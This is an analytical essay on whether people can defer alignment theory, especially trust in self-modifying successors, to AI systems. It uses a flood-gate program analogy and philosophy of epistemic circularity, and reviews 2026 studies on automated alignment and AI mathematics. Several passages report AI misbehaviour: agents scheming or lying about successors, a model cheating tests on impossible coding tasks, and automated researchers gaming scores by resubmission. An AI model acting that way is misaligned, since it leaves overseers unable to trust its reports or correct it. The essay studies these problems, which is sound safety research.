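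Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an example. *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (Yudkowsky, 2004) quotes a proposal by Dai in which a verifier accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof that it increases expected utility. The verifier's axioms contain the formula for utility. If that formula counts only 990 houses, the verifier will reject a rewrite that protects the other ten but harms the 990 at all. Even a perfectly reliable verifier would do this, because it checks the proof against the formula and has no other standard for judging the formula.

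A sufficiently intelligent Program B would probably realise what the engineers meant, but its goal would still be to protect the houses on its map, even if it knew the map was a mistake. A better design would give it the goal of protecting whatever the engineers want it to protect. The omission would then be a factual error, which the program would have reason to correct as soon as it saw the new map. But the engineers would now have to specify correctly whose wishes count and how the program should learn them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* gives reasons to expect mistakes here, because human values are complex and hard to specify.

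Letting the AI refine its values until they are consistent doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, many proposals of this kind have a self-referential test for when to stop, and errors in the setup are likely to make the process stop in the wrong place. Someone who revises their moral views until they are consistent may stop with mistaken views, because mistaken views can be consistent too. Program B might check all its judgements about floods, find that each follows from its concern for the 990 houses, and conclude that it has nothing to correct.

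People aren't certain to do better. *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* argues that a human team is very unlikely to completely and correctly solve the many philosophical problems involved in building a safe AI. Fallenstein agreed that relying on such a team seemed dangerous, and thought the AI's design should probably include some way for it to improve on its makers' philosophy. This is a good reason to leave some questions open for the AI, but its makers still have to give it a correct method for answering them.

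### Checking the goal before it becomes permanent

Deferral makes sense under the strong form of the obstacle view. If an AI can't improve without a solution, it has a reason to look for one, and it stays as it is until it finds one. It can then improve, and on this view nothing else was missing, so Programs A and B would count equally as successes. This leaves open whether anyone should want Program B to improve. Self-improving systems have also already improved without the solution that the strong form treats as necessary.

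Deferral suits the weak form only if the first AI's goals are already right and stay right until it has its solution, so somebody has to check them. The engineers can't do this from the programs' records, because A and B behaved identically for ten years. They could distinguish the two only with a test that involved the far bank and a program that already knew how to divert the flood, and an engineer who knew to set up that test would already suspect the map. Asking the program wouldn't reliably reveal the difference either, because Program B could sincerely report that it protects the whole town, and its own theory of successor trust would support its plans.

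The engineers could find the error if they understood how the program represents the town and how that affects its choice of successor. Otherwise, they would need another reason for confidence, such as good evidence that the program will accept a new map even after many rewrites. Fallback arrangements, such as being able to restore the old version, also help, but an engineer still has to notice that something is wrong.

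One commenter in the 2013 thread guessed that people probably can't build powerful agents without understanding reasoning well. If so, the builders will have much of the understanding they need by the time they have to check an AI's goals, and early research will have made little difference. But the commenter also allowed for the case that worried Soares, in which people build such agents without that understanding. People who had never heard of proofs or probabilities might still build capable neural networks by trial and error, though knowing about both would help them work out what the networks would do. Today's developers know a great deal about probability, but they still can't read off a trained network's goals, and they wouldn't know those goals even if the network found a correct solution to successor trust.

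## Deferral under the understanding view

On the understanding view, people want a theory of successor trust so they can judge a design before they rely on it. Deferral fails them in three separate ways: the theory comes after the decision, they have no good reason to believe it, and they don't understand it.

### The theory comes after the decision

Someone has to decide whether to switch on the sluice-gate program, and later whether to let it rewrite itself. Under deferral, an AI capable enough to work out the theory has to be running before the theory exists, so whoever switches that AI on does so without the theory.

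The obstacle view sets a different deadline, since the AI only has to find its solution before a bad rewrite does harm. An AI could meet that deadline by solving successor trust in its first second, before changing any of its own code, but its engineers would already have switched it on without knowing whether they should.

How much this matters depends on what the engineers can undo. Suppose a sound program would save the town $20 million, an unsound one would cause a flood costing $100 million, and the engineers think there is a 10% chance that theirs is unsound. Running it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 million on average, so they run it. If they had a theory that let them determine for certain whether the program was sound, they would run it only if it was, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = $18 million on average. Having the theory before they decide is therefore worth $10 million. If it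 arrives too late to stop the program, it is worth nothing. If it arrives in time for them to shut the program down and avoid half the damage, the average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = $13 million, so the theory is worth $5 million.

A theory that arrives late may therefore be good enough for a program with a working off switch. It would not help in the case that worried Fallenstein, where an early rewrite of the AI causes damage only after nobody can stop it.

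The engineers also have more than one decision to make. They might run the program on an isolated computer, get the theory from it, and only then decide whether to connect it to the gates. A theory from one town's program could also help another town judge a later design. The timing objection applies in full only to the first design that can produce the theory, and to whatever people have to entrust to it to get the theory. However, people will have the least experience with that design.

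### Taking the AI's word for it

Suppose the theory does arrive in time. The program, still on its isolated computer, prints 400 pages of mathematics and concludes that programs built like it keep their goals through any number of rewrites. No engineer can follow the argument. The circularity objection is that these pages give them no reason to connect the program to the gates:

1. Without the theory, people don't have enough reason to be confident in the AI, which is why they wanted the theory.
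2. They can't check the theory, so their only reason to believe it is that the AI produced it.
3. That is a good reason only if they already have enough reason to be confident in the AI.

If all three are true, the theory can't supply the missing confidence, because people need that confidence before they can believe the theory.

*Epistemic Circularity*, a short LessWrong post, links this kind of problem to AI safety. The writer calls the problem a crux of their thinking about "philosophical conservatism for alignment research" and is surprised that the forum had not taken it up, but doesn't give an argument. Philosophers have argued about the problem at length, but they were writing about eyesight, fuel gauges and gurus. Applying their arguments to an AI that supplies a theory of its own trustworthiness goes beyond what they claimed.

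According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. He would say yes whether or not he was honest. Few engineers would ask their program directly whether it can be trusted, but they can make the same mistake in a less obvious way.

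In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a kind of reasoning he called bootstrapping. In his example, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. After many days of this, she has a perfect record of correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with this reasoning.

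The engineers would be bootstrapping if they compared the program's morning forecasts of the river level with evening readings from the program's own sensors, and counted a year of matches as a year of successes. If nobody has looked at the river, the record shows only that the program's forecasts match its own readings. A painted post on the riverbank would give the engineers an independent check, as a dipstick would give Roxanne.

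Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to accept her conclusion. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable, because it makes learning that the source is reliable too easy. Requiring people to know about the reliability first, which is roughly premise 3, avoids this problem. But if that rule covers every source, nobody can gain any knowledge. To know that eyesight is reliable, people would need beliefs from another source, which they would first have to know was reliable, and so on until they ran out of sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

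### Whether a circular argument can justify anything

William Alston, who introduced the term "epistemic circularity", thought that such arguments could justify their conclusions. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) considers someone who checks a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% are true and concludes that the senses are reliable. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion is not one of the premises, but the person had to use their senses to check the sample. According to Alston, this reliance need not ruin the argument. Suppose that a belief about a tree is justified if it comes from the experience of seeing one and there is no strong reason to doubt it. Then people can be justified in believing the premises without first being justified in believing that their senses are reliable, and the premises can justify the conclusion.

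If the same were true of the sluice-gate program, the engineers could be justified in accepting its theory, provided the program is reliable. But they wanted the theory so that they could find out whether it is. Alston himself saw the problem, and wrote in 1993 that this sort of defence offers "a stone instead of bread", because crystal-gazers could defend their practice the same way. If crystal-gazing is reliable, they can use its record to show that it is. *Epistemic Circularity* had also already argued that a circular argument can't, at least in practice, rationally convince anyone who doesn't already accept the conclusion.

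The theory can, however, take people from relying on something in practice to saying outright that it is reliable, which is awkward for anyone who defers. Engineers who have run the program for ten years already rely on it. They are likely to find the theory's 400 pages reassuring, though the same pages should not have persuaded them to switch the program on. When the theory comes late, its circularity is also harder to notice.

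Philosophers still disagree about how much of this to accept. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that Alston's view has greater drawbacks than even he thought, while *Easy knowledge* (2005) suggests ways to address Cohen's problem without requiring people to know first that a source is reliable.

The engineers don't have to wait for the outcome, because the program is unlike eyesight. Alston called a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. Sight, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. People also can't stop using them, which Alston later gave as a practical reason for relying on them. The sluice-gate program isn't basic, because the engineers can check it by looking at the river or inspecting the code. They can also leave it switched off. They can therefore demand an independent reason to trust it without doubting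 everything else.

They also have an actual doubt, whereas Roxanne was only ignorant. Someone who suspects that their colour vision is faulty can't check it by looking at more colours, because they have the same reason to doubt those judgements. Premise 3 is much easier to defend if it covers only sources that people have reason to doubt and can do without, and this narrower version is enough for the circularity objection.

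### A certificate that any program would give

Another argument does not rely on premise 3. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* starts from the old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. For example, a king wants to know whether his jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he is, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. Giacomo is a ladies' man and every story he tells is true, but the king learns nothing, because he would have heard convincing stories in any case.

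Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it exactly. Let p be the claim in question, here "the program is trustworthy". Let t₁ be a time before the investigation and t₂ a time after it. The investigation is no-lose if:

1. at t₁, the investigators have no justification for p;
2. at t₁, they know that they will have no justification for not-p at t₂;
3. at t₁, they know that if p is true, they will have justification for p at t₂.

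Titelbaum argues that no correct account of justification allows all three conditions to hold at once, apart from a few odd cases, such as memory loss. For the engineers, the first condition holds because they are still looking for a reason to trust the program. The second holds if any program, trustworthy or not, would produce a theory implying that the program is trustworthy. In that case, the third must be false, so the theory gives them no justification for trusting the program, even if the program is trustworthy and the theory is correct.

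An untrustworthy program wouldn't have to lie. Program B, with its old map, could correctly prove that its successors will keep its goal, and Program A would print the same proof.

A developer who trains a model until it gives reassuring answers about its own safety is in something like the king's position. The answers may be true, but the developer would have kept training until the model gave them even if they were false.

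In practice the second condition may hold only partly, because some untrustworthy programs will fail to produce a convincing theory. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident in their program and every trustworthy program would certify itself. If every untrustworthy program would too, the certificate leaves their confidence at 90%. If half the untrustworthy ones would fail, their confidence rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. The gain depends entirely on how often untrustworthy programs fail to certify themselves, which becomes less likely as the AI becomes more capable.

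A theory's proof of its own consistency is an example of a certificate that is no evidence of quality. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory like PA can't prove its own consistency, but an inconsistent one can, because it can prove anything. If it proves both P and not-P, it can prove "P or Q" from P, for any statement Q, and then prove Q from "P or Q" and not-P. Q could be the statement that the theory is consistent. Someone who accepted only theories that proved their own consistency would therefore reject every consistent theory like PA.

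Waiting for a theory to prove its own inconsistency would be no more reliable, because a consistent theory can do this too. One example is PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't refute the new axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent. But the enlarged theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself.

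This is only an analogy for the human case. No theorem prevents a trustworthy AI from saying that it is trustworthy, or from giving a good argument for it. A formal theory of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency, but an AI's claim to be trustworthy is very little evidence either way. Consistency is also far less than people want from an AI, since a program can reason consistently about how to flood a town. Mathematicians can also get evidence about PA by proving its consistency in a different theory, such as PA+1. They then have to trust PA+1, but they aren't relying on PA to prove its own consistency. So Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out people finding out whether an AI is trustworthy, or an AI helping them do it.

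### Trusting it about mathematics

Perhaps the engineers could avoid the circle by asking for a general theory of successors and applying it to the program themselves, rather than asking whether the program is trustworthy.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that this helps. Barnett imagines Raymond, a visitor to an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond meets a stranger, asks him whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that this is a mistake because Raymond has no reason to believe the stranger about anything, including whether he is a knight. On this account, if a program's reliability is in doubt, a general theory it produces deserves no more trust than its opinion of itself.

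But Barnett's account also suggests that if people already have good reason to trust a source on some subject, they can believe what it says on that subject, even when it bears on the source itself. Alston similarly concedes that someone who sees a typewriter may be assuming only that sight is reliable for objects like typewriters, not that all the senses are reliable about everything. So the engineers might check a thousand of the program's theorems, find them all correct, and conclude that it is good at mathematics. They could then accept its theorem about successors and use it to gain confidence in how the program will run the dam. This reasoning would not be circular, because it starts from confidence in the program's mathematics and ends with confidence in its goals.

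The weakness in this plan is that a record of correct theorems is much better evidence of the program's competence than of its honesty about the one theorem that matters, the theorem about successors. A program whose goal is to flood the town has a motive to give a false theorem about successors but no motive to give false theorems about prime numbers, so its first thousand theorems would be correct too. To believe the successor theorem without checking it, the engineers already need some of the confidence in the program's goals that they hoped the theorem would give them.

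### When only the AI understands

Suppose the theory arrives before anyone connects the program to the gates, and the engineers somehow know that the theory is correct and applies to their program. Timing and circularity are then no longer problems. The engineers know that the program will keep its goal, but they don't know why, and on the understanding view the purpose of the research was to understand why.

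This comprehension objection has two premises. The first is the understanding view itself, that people need to understand why a design deserves their confidence. The second is that they don't gain this understanding just because an AI has it or tells them its conclusion. That premise depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute about testimony, meaning telling someone something. Everyone in the dispute accepts that people can gain knowledge through testimony, but they disagree about whether people can gain understanding that way.

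Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man whose house burned down because of faulty wiring. The man tells his young son the cause, and the boy believes him but hardly understands why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The boy couldn't say whether new wiring would make the next house safer. Likewise, engineers who have only the theory's conclusion would have to go back and ask the program whether a second reservoir would make its next rewrite riskier.

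Alison Hills argued in 2009 that understanding why something is so can't relate to testimony in the same way as knowing why. Her account of moral understanding suggests a reason. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa 2017) describes Hills as taking such understanding to be a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Applied to successor trust, this would mean an engineer understands the theory if she can explain why the program keeps its goal, follow a colleague's explanation, and work out what follows for a different program. Just being told that the program is safe gives her none of these abilities.

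Sliwa considers Hills's account too narrow and holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. If this is applied to successor trust, understanding is the ability to know which designs deserve confidence. Hearing a verdict on one design doesn't give an engineer that ability, so the comprehension objection seems to hold on both accounts.

Other critics challenge it more seriously. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, describes Hills's side as the standard view, going back to Plato, but doubts that understanding and knowledge differ as sharply as it requires. Someone who has heard about the faulty wiring, but can't see how wiring causes fires, might say that they don't really know why the house burned down. They might also say that they understand why it burned down but not how the fire started. Hazlett also questions the argument that understanding takes effort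 while believing what one hears does not. A person who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it understands at once what happened, while it can take a lot of work to find out what an expert means and whether to believe them. However, Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside because it raises further questions, and a theory of successor trust would be largely mathematical.

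The most useful criticism comes from Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015), which argues that people can get understanding directly from testimony when the matter is easy, either for anyone or for someone with their background. For example, a baseball pitcher sometimes deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base. An experienced fan who hears that the next batter is weak immediately understands why, but a newcomer may still be puzzled. On this account, specialists in successor trust might come to understand an AI's theory just by reading it.

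Deferral makes it unlikely that there will be any human specialists. People become specialists by trying things, getting stuck and finding out which assumptions fail, and deferral leaves that work to AI. By the time the AI has something to explain, people will have less of the background that would make the explanation easy to follow.

An AI might still teach people the theory. Linda Zagzebski, who agrees with Hills about testimony, allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* holds that a speaker can't plausibly hand over an understanding of a whole subject, but this doesn't rule out lessons. If people study the theory until they can use it themselves, before relying on the AI, the comprehension objection no longer applies, but they are also no longer fully deferring to the AI.

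### What the objections assume

The case against deferral assumes that people have to judge the same AI that supplies the theory, that they accept the theory without checking it, and that nothing else gives them enough confidence. Any of these assumptions can be false, and different objections fail depending on which one is.

| If this assumption is false | Timing | Circularity | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
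| The AI that supplies the theory is the one to be judged | Fails for the design being judged | Moves to the supplier | Stands |
| People take the AI's word | Stands | Fails as far as they can check | Fails only if they learn the theory |
| Nothing else gives enough confidence | Fails | Fails | Stands, but matters less |

A separate AI that only does mathematics could supply the theory before the engineers switch the gate program on. The gate program would no longer be vouching for itself, but the engineers would need a reason to trust the mathematical AI. If they relied on a third AI for that, they would need a reason to trust the third. The arrangement still helps if the mathematical AI is easier to judge than the gate program, for example because it has no access to the gates and nothing to gain from a flood. But if the same company built both systems from the same old map, the mathematical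 AI may approve of Program B for the same reason that Program B approves of itself.

The engineers might instead check the theory. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. If they have good reason to trust the checker, they can rely on it to reject invalid steps, even in a proof written by a program whose goal is to flood the town. But the checker can't test whether the theorem's definition of a dry town matches theirs, or whether their program meets the theorem's assumptions. To judge that, somebody has to understand at least what the theorem states. The engineers may also have a fully checked proof and still not understand why the program keeps its goal. To learn why, they would have to study the theory, which takes time, so the timing objection gets stronger unless they wait.

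Dropping the last assumption weakens the case against deferral the most. If tests, a long record or a dependable off switch already give the engineers enough confidence, they had good grounds for running the program before the theory existed, and they have an independent reason to trust its output. They still don't understand why the program is safe, but people took aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. However, this defence of deferral rejects the understanding view, because people would no longer need the theory to make their decision.

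The last assumption may also hold for some decisions and not others. Checking a thousand of an AI's theorems and keeping it confined might give people enough confidence to let it do mathematics, but not nearly enough to let it rewrite itself a billion times. People could then accept the AI's help with the theory, as long as they did not treat that confidence as enough to let it rewrite itself.

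## Letting AI do part of the work

Under partial deferral, AI does some of the theoretical work, but people still learn and judge the result before they rely on it. The engineers at the dam could do this by studying the program's 400 pages before connecting it to the gates, getting the theory from a weaker AI, running the proofs through a small checking program, or choosing the concepts themselves and leaving only the mathematics to AI. These arrangements differ in how well they answer the objections about timing, circularity and comprehension.

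### Studying the theory first

Engineers who study the pages until they can use the theory themselves understand it and have their own reason to believe it.

Studying the theory before running the program causes delay. In the earlier example, running the program at once was worth $8 million on average. Suppose studying the theory settles whether the program is sound, but the delay costs the town c million of the $20 million that a sound program would save. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (20 − c) million dollars on average, which is more than $8 million if c is below about 11. A company with a competitor close behind may think waiting costs it much more than that.

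It is less clear that people could do the studying. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Professional mathematicians struggled to read some of them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number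 theory, his own field, and thought seven were relevant, and only one of the 30 had a computer-verified proof.

Some of this is bad writing, which an editor or another AI could improve. But Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found differences in the proofs themselves. He compared computer-checkable proofs from 96 OpenAI projects with mathlib, the main library of such proofs. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it often shortens a proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% for mathlib's. A step that a mathematician proves once and reuses is often an idea worth learning, so a proof without such steps may be harder to learn from. However, Aryal measured code written for a computer, which is only indirect evidence about explanations written for people.

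A theory of successor trust would also have far fewer qualified readers than number theory has, because hardly anyone works on tiling.

People can insist on waiting until they are convinced that an AI's work is correct. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, is mathematically well defined. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Waiting does little harm here, because physicists already use the theory and nobody is waiting for the proof before putting a system into use.

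### A weaker AI vouches for a stronger one

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that repeats this arrangement. Agent 0 helps people find out whether Agent 1 is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the evidence against scheming is good enough, people deploy Agent 1, which helps them assess Agent 2, and so on up to an AI far more capable than any person. The hope is that each step is small enough for the earlier agent to do the research the next one requires.

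This answers the timing objection for the gate program but doesn't help with comprehension. If nobody reads what the agents write, the chain amounts to full deferral, one step at a time. The circularity objection still applies, but further down the chain, closer to Agent 0.

Suppose the chain has five links, each with a 95% chance of being sound. If the links fail independently, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% confident in the whole chain, the engineers would need to be about 99% confident in each link. They also can't rely on a later link to repair an earlier one, since a scheming agent may lie about its successor.

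Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated, because AI agents share weights, training processes and data. If the links in a chain all fail together, as with rewrites that share a single risk, the whole chain is still sound 95% of the time. But correlated errors can also make the 95% figure wrong.

For example, suppose the engineers are 80% confident in the next agent before giving it two tests. A sound agent passes both, while an unsound one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, an unsound agent has a 4% chance of passing both, so two passes should raise the engineers' confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.04), or about 99%. If both tests miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing, and their confidence should rise only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95%. Over five independent links, engineers who overlook this overlap between the tests will think the chain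 is about 95% likely to be sound, when the right figure is about 78%.

No earlier AI can check Agent 0, and Bowkis and colleagues' plan requires that Agent 0 not be scheming. The chain can't be more reliable than this first link. If the engineers are 80% sure of Agent 0 and 95% sure of each of the next four links, they can be only about 65% sure of the whole chain. Their confidence in Agent 0 has to come from ordinary evidence. They can test it, check its results by hand and keep it on an isolated computer, and it may be too weak to keep up a long deception.

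But an AI weak enough for people to judge in this way is probably too weak to work out a theory of successor trust. A later agent, perhaps Agent 3, would have to produce the theory, and by then people would have approved three successors without it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something like a single link in a chain of AIs that each align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72%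 for the released Opus 4.8.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the two models are close in general capability, with index scores of 156 and 158. Sonnet 5 also supplied only the training data, and the judgment of whether its successor deserved trust came from the audit.

### A small program checks the proofs

The most widely discussed proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. Such checking answers the circularity objection for the proof, but not for its assumptions.

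The third tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues shows how much this leaves open. It relies on an assumption they call Fine-Grained Fairness. Suppose that while the river is low, the sluice-gate program considers rewriting its entry for a high river to "open the gates". Under the assumption, this has the same expected utility as only going through the motions of rewriting in a case where the program would open the gates at high river anyway. Together with the theorem's other assumptions, this implies that the program never strictly prefers to modify itself.

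Now suppose the real program needs ten minutes to work out what to do when the river rises. If it has rewritten the entry in advance, it can look up the answer and open the gates at once, which prevents $50,000 of damage on average. Fine-Grained Fairness is false for this program because rewriting is worth $50,000 more, even though both options lead to the same gate setting. The program therefore has a good reason to modify itself, although the theorem is true and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. To find the problem, an engineer has to consider how long the program takes to decide, because rechecking the proof won't reveal it.

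Writing the theorem in Lean would also require choices that the paper leaves open. The agent in the theorem estimates the value of doing whatever it will later estimate to be best, so one expectation is nested inside another. Demski and colleagues point out that a probability distribution can reason about itself only within limits, and that an explicit framework for this would improve their result. If an AI formalises the theorem, it may choose the framework too, and Lean will accept any definitions that let the proof go through.

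The proof people read may also not be the one the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This confirmed the statement but not the argument they had supplied.

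Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much harder case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean version. In one lemma, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five because its argument is different. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen told reporters he believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

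This matters to engineers who want both to check the theory and to learn it, because the computer may verify one argument while they study another. They would then be right that their program keeps its goal but could be wrong about why, and they might apply the same faulty reasoning to the next program.

### People choose the concepts

The engineers could decide what counts as a dry town, what counts as a successor and which assumptions are true of their program. An AI would then look for a proof, and Lean would check it. This division of labour answers the circularity objection better than checking alone, because people supply the assumptions that Lean can't check. It also partly answers the comprehension objection. The engineers would know what the theorem means and when it applies, though they might not know why it is true, just as engineers often use formulas they can't derive.

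The two kinds of work are hard to separate, however, because researchers often discover that a concept is wrong by trying to prove something with it. If AI does all the proving, people may see only the finished theorem and whatever assumption made the proof work. For instance, an AI that only had to produce a proof Lean accepts would have no reason to point out that one of the third tiling theorem's assumptions almost violates the Vingean principle.

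If AI can find proofs with little computing, it could also help people choose better concepts. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's results took on average as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, a researcher could submit a hundred versions of an assumption and see which ones lead to a theorem. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that an assumption is too weak, but a proof from a weaker assumption would be an immediate improvement.

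What an agent has observed when it has only thought for longer is an open question that involves both kinds of work. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's full list of beliefs as its observation. This creates a mathematical problem for a logical inductor, the idealised reasoner they start from. At any moment it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of the statements that have one. The agent therefore has no probability for what it might "observe". Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend its probabilities to such long statements.

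An AI might well find constructions like Eisenstat's. But someone first had to decide that it made sense to treat beliefs as observations, and no proof could settle that question.

| Arrangement | Timing | Circularity | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People study the theory first | Answered if they wait | Answered as far as they can check | Answered if they succeed |
| A weaker AI supplies the theory | Answered for the stronger AI | Moves to the first AI in the chain | Not answered |
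| A small program checks the proofs | Answered if people wait for the proofs | Answered for the proofs but not the assumptions | Not answered |
| People choose the concepts and AI does the mathematics | Answered if people wait for the results | Answered if people can check the proofs | Partly answered |

### What has changed since 2025

In the 2025 discussion of anti-slop interventions, Demski said AI could be useful for tiling research if it were less likely to produce fake proofs. He considered the models of the time worse than useless for this, because they produced good-looking answers at the expense of correctness. He thought the same of any technical branch of AI safety where AI could help turn ideas into definitions and prove conjectures.

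Towards_Keeperhood found this plausible if mathematics was the bottleneck. They expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and perhaps at formalising conjectures, but were much more pessimistic about it finding good formal representations of ideas. They asked Demski whether mathematical skill alone would be enough. He replied that important mathematical and conceptual work remained, and that proving new theorems involves coming up with new concepts, formalising them and finding the right proofs. He compared AI's part to a robot doing the heavy lifting in a job.

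Fake proofs have since become less of an obstacle, mainly because AI can now write many of its proofs in Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems and noted that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By October, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's large release had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

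The release also showed why the other results need checking. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. So Demski's condition is now largely met for theorems that AI can formalise, but less so for work that nobody can check mechanically. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

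The release is weaker evidence about conceptual work. The problems came from established fields such as number theory and operator algebras, where the model could work with definitions people had already developed. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. It also reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can find interesting questions within an existing theory. That is a conceptual skill, but it is still a long way from deciding how to define trust between agents when there is no agreed theory to start from.

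The main experiment by Chen and colleagues was closer to safety research. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or flattering agreement with the user, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small model. For each failure, the model trained with the leading method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

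Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the AI from a human idea made no difference, which might suggest that AI no longer needs people for the conceptual part.

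But people had already done much of that part by deciding which ten failures mattered and building benchmarks to score each one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AI researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Successor trust is an extreme case of this problem, since nobody can measure how the millionth successor will behave. Even with good benchmarks, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

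In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task with no score to optimise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

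The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they dismissed those ideas based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

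Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Newer models may also do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But the judgement these agents lacked is important in tiling research. Demski and colleagues already had a valid theorem about UDT 1.0, but they looked for a better one because the theorem assumed too much. An agent that behaved like those in the experiment would probably have added a caveat and submitted the theorem.
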